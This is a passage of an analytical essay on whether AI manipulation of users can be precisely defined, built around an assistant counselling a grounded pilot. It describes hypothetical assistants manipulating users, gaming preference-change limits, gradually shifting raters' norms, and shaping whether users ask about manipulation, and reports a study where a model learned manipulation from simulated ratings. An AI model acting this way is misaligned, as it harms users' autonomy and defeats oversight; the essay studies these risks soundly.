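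In the comments on Byrnes's essay, the researcher Abram Demski offers another test of legitimacy. He starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that people should normally trust their own future opinions. Exceptions include the opinions they will have when drunk or after someone has deceived them about their own memory. Demski calls a change legitimate if it deserves this trust. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust the judgement they would have after taking it. The pilot could likewise ask whether she now trusts the person she would be after six months of these conversations. Demski concedes that this doesn't explain what makes a change trustworthy, and he expects the answer to be as complicated as human values.

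Kanwal and Tran propose limits that a computer could check, if it could measure preferences. The limits apply to the gap between what a person wants under the system's plan and what she would want under a baseline. The gap must never exceed a set maximum, and its sum over time must stay within a budget.

Suppose the pilot's attachment to flying is 90 out of 100. It would fall by one point a month on its own, but falls by three with the assistant's help. After a year it is 54 instead of 78, a gap of 24. The twelve monthly gaps add up to 2 + 4 + … + 24 = 156. If the gap stayed at 24, each further year would add 288. A lasting change would therefore eventually use up any budget, however gently the assistant brought it about, unless the designers stopped counting the gap.

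Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap at each moment. A system could therefore make the whole permitted change overnight. The formula also compares averages. If a system had an even chance of raising a person's attachment by 30 points or lowering it by 30, the average gap would be zero. Designers could fix both faults by limiting the change from one month to the next and measuring the gap in each possible outcome.

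The choice of baseline is harder to fix. Kanwal and Tran accept that how a person would develop without intervention can be the wrong baseline, for example if that person is heading into addiction. They suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor. For the pilot it could be a good grief counsellor, so the assistant could change her about as much as a counsellor would. This is a much better standard than inaction because it allows the help she wants but still limits it. But somebody has to decide what a good counsellor would do, and that decision already depends on telling counsel from manipulation.

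A limit on size also treats a 24-point change produced by belittling the same as one produced by patient grieving. Kanwal and Tran have other conditions that help with this. One is that the system must not, on average, reduce the accuracy of beliefs that shape what people want. That would stop the assistant from telling the pilot that nobody ever gets a certificate back, but not from keeping quiet about the reviews. Another is that the system should preserve people's options while it is unsure what they want, so the assistant might encourage her to keep up her training until she has decided. A third is that it should avoid conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values. The assistant could satisfy this by wearing away her sense of herself as a pilot, because nothing in her would then conflict with a desk job.

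### Learning the line from human judgement

Perhaps nobody needs to write a definition, because a system could learn from many examples which kinds of influence people find acceptable, and avoid the rest. Raters who read the pilot's conversations would probably approve of the help with grief and mark the belittling as manipulation, even if they couldn't state the principle. Byrnes expects people who work on language models to find this answer obvious. He declines to comment on those models, but doubts that learning from examples would be enough for the brain-like AI he studies.

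He worries that human judgement can drift. He imagines a system that aims both to give people pleasure and to follow social norms. Without planning to, it might gradually shift the norms until people accepted a future that contained nothing but pleasure. It would never have to do anything that people at the time considered manipulation.

Small changes in what raters accept can add up. If each year's raters accepted influence 2% stronger than the previous year's raters did, then after 35 years raters would accept influence twice as strong. Keeping today's raters' verdicts forever would stop the drift, but would also preserve their mistakes. Designers could slow the drift by recruiting raters who don't use the system, though new norms would still reach them through friends and colleagues who do.

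Commenters on Byrnes's essay debated whether it would help to have an AI disclose its own manipulation. One imagined an AI that is fond of pink ponies but follows instructions. Its user tells it to report anything she might consider manipulative, and it admits that it keeps describing futures in ways that make ponies look wonderful, so she can tell it to stop. Another commenter replied that such a system could influence whether she ever asks about manipulation, or choose methods that sound harmless when described honestly. The user would not consider the result severe manipulation, even though someone reading the story might.

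The first commenter replied that a system that wants to follow her instructions would not want to get round them. That is fair, and it shows how much depends on the system's other goals. Learned judgement is a reasonable guide for a system that is trying to respect it, but it does little to stop one that gains by changing the people whose judgement it learned.

### Byrnes's case that there is no precise line

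Byrnes suspects that all these proposals fail because manipulation and empowerment may have no precise definition that AI designers could use.

1. People intuitively treat a person's will as a first cause, with nothing behind it.
2. They call someone manipulated when the causes of her action seem to lead back to another person's will instead of her own. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, Bob seems to be the real cause.
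3. But no will is a first cause. People's deepest desires depend on their biology, upbringing and circumstances.
4. A very capable AI would understand this, and would see people as systems that respond predictably to whatever happens to them.
5. The idea of manipulation would then have little hold on its plans.

Byrnes adds that people already use the word "manipulation" to suit themselves. Those who are good at influencing others tend to call what they do inspiration or leadership. He expects that an AI with a rule against manipulation and a strong goal of its own could likewise describe whatever it did as helpful counsel.

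The first three steps don't show that the idea of manipulation is useless, though they may well describe how people came by it. A commenter defined deceptive manipulation without mentioning free will. On this definition, one agent tells another something false or incomplete, which predictably leads the other to act on a mistaken belief in a way that serves the first. Several philosophical accounts, including Colburn's test for hidden influence and Klenk's test for indifference to good reasons, also make sense even if physics determines every human thought.

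Byrnes said in the comments that his discussion of free will is mainly background, and that the important part is his review of the proposals. That seems right, since his pessimism is justified to the extent that each proposal fails, whether or not people believe in free will.

John Wentworth gave a reason to expect that a precise definition exists. He argued that a general intelligence solves big problems by splitting them into smaller ones. If the part working on one small problem could take over the others for its own purposes, the system would stop working, so any successful intelligence must contain some form of non-manipulation between its parts. Byrnes replied that people manage by keeping the larger goal at the back of their minds. Someone drying a sweater in a hurry remembers that she wants to look nice in it, so she doesn't shrink it in a hot dryer. Wentworth answered that people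 often get absorbed in a small task and forget what it was for. Even if he is right about intelligence, the parts of one mind can be checked against a shared purpose, whereas the pilot is still working out what she wants.

Byrnes also criticised Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, which proposes that AI should maximise people's power over their own futures. Byrnes understood Cannell to expect that an AI would learn to protect itself from manipulation and then extend the same protection to people. Byrnes doubted this would work, because an AI that only wants paperclips protects its goal in order to get more paperclips, and has nothing like a person's uncertainty about what to want.

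Cannell replied that Byrnes had misread the passage, which concerned technical choices in defining empowerment. He agreed that an AI seeking only its own power would be dangerous. He also granted that an AI trying to empower people might sometimes find that manipulating them was the best way to expand their long-term potential. In his view, any alignment method faces this trade-off, as parents do with their children. If so, an empowerment constraint doesn't rule out manipulation, and ruling it out requires a further rule.

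Another commenter thought the problem has no perfect solution but may have satisfactory ones, because people can make judgement calls that a formula cannot. This seems more reasonable than giving up on the problem when people can still inspect and correct the assistants involved.

### What developers tell their systems

Developers already write such rules in ordinary language. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, prohibits techniques that exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also includes a disclosure test, under which something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing her.

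Under these rules Claude could help the pilot to grieve and tell her about the reviews. A hidden campaign to make flying seem childish would fail the test of disclosure. An open campaign might pass if she had asked for exactly that, but Claude would then have to judge whether the method exploited her distress. Another consideration in the constitution is whether people would, on reflection, endorse how they rely on Claude. This brings back the wiser self as a guide for judgement instead of a formula.

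The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that the assistant should not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. They list psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as possible ways of steering. This resembles the idea of influencing people without aiming to, though the Spec applies it to the model's conduct and leaves the reward used in training to other documents. The rule doesn't fit the pilot's case well, because an assistant that hid the reviews to help her care less would be serving her request, not an agenda of its own. A separate rule against misleading people by omission covers that case better.

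Both texts rely on a model that understands them and tries to comply. They say much less about what happens if training rewards something else. Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate when it was trained on ratings from simulated users, so a company that wants its model to follow a written rule would also need to check whether training rewards the model more for breaking it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets a threshold for a model's ability to manipulate people. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Reaching the threshold would call for extra precautions from the company. This is useful against a propaganda campaign or a large fraud. But like the ban in the EU's AI Act,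 the threshold depends on harm, and a pilot who no longer misses flying would probably not count as harmed.
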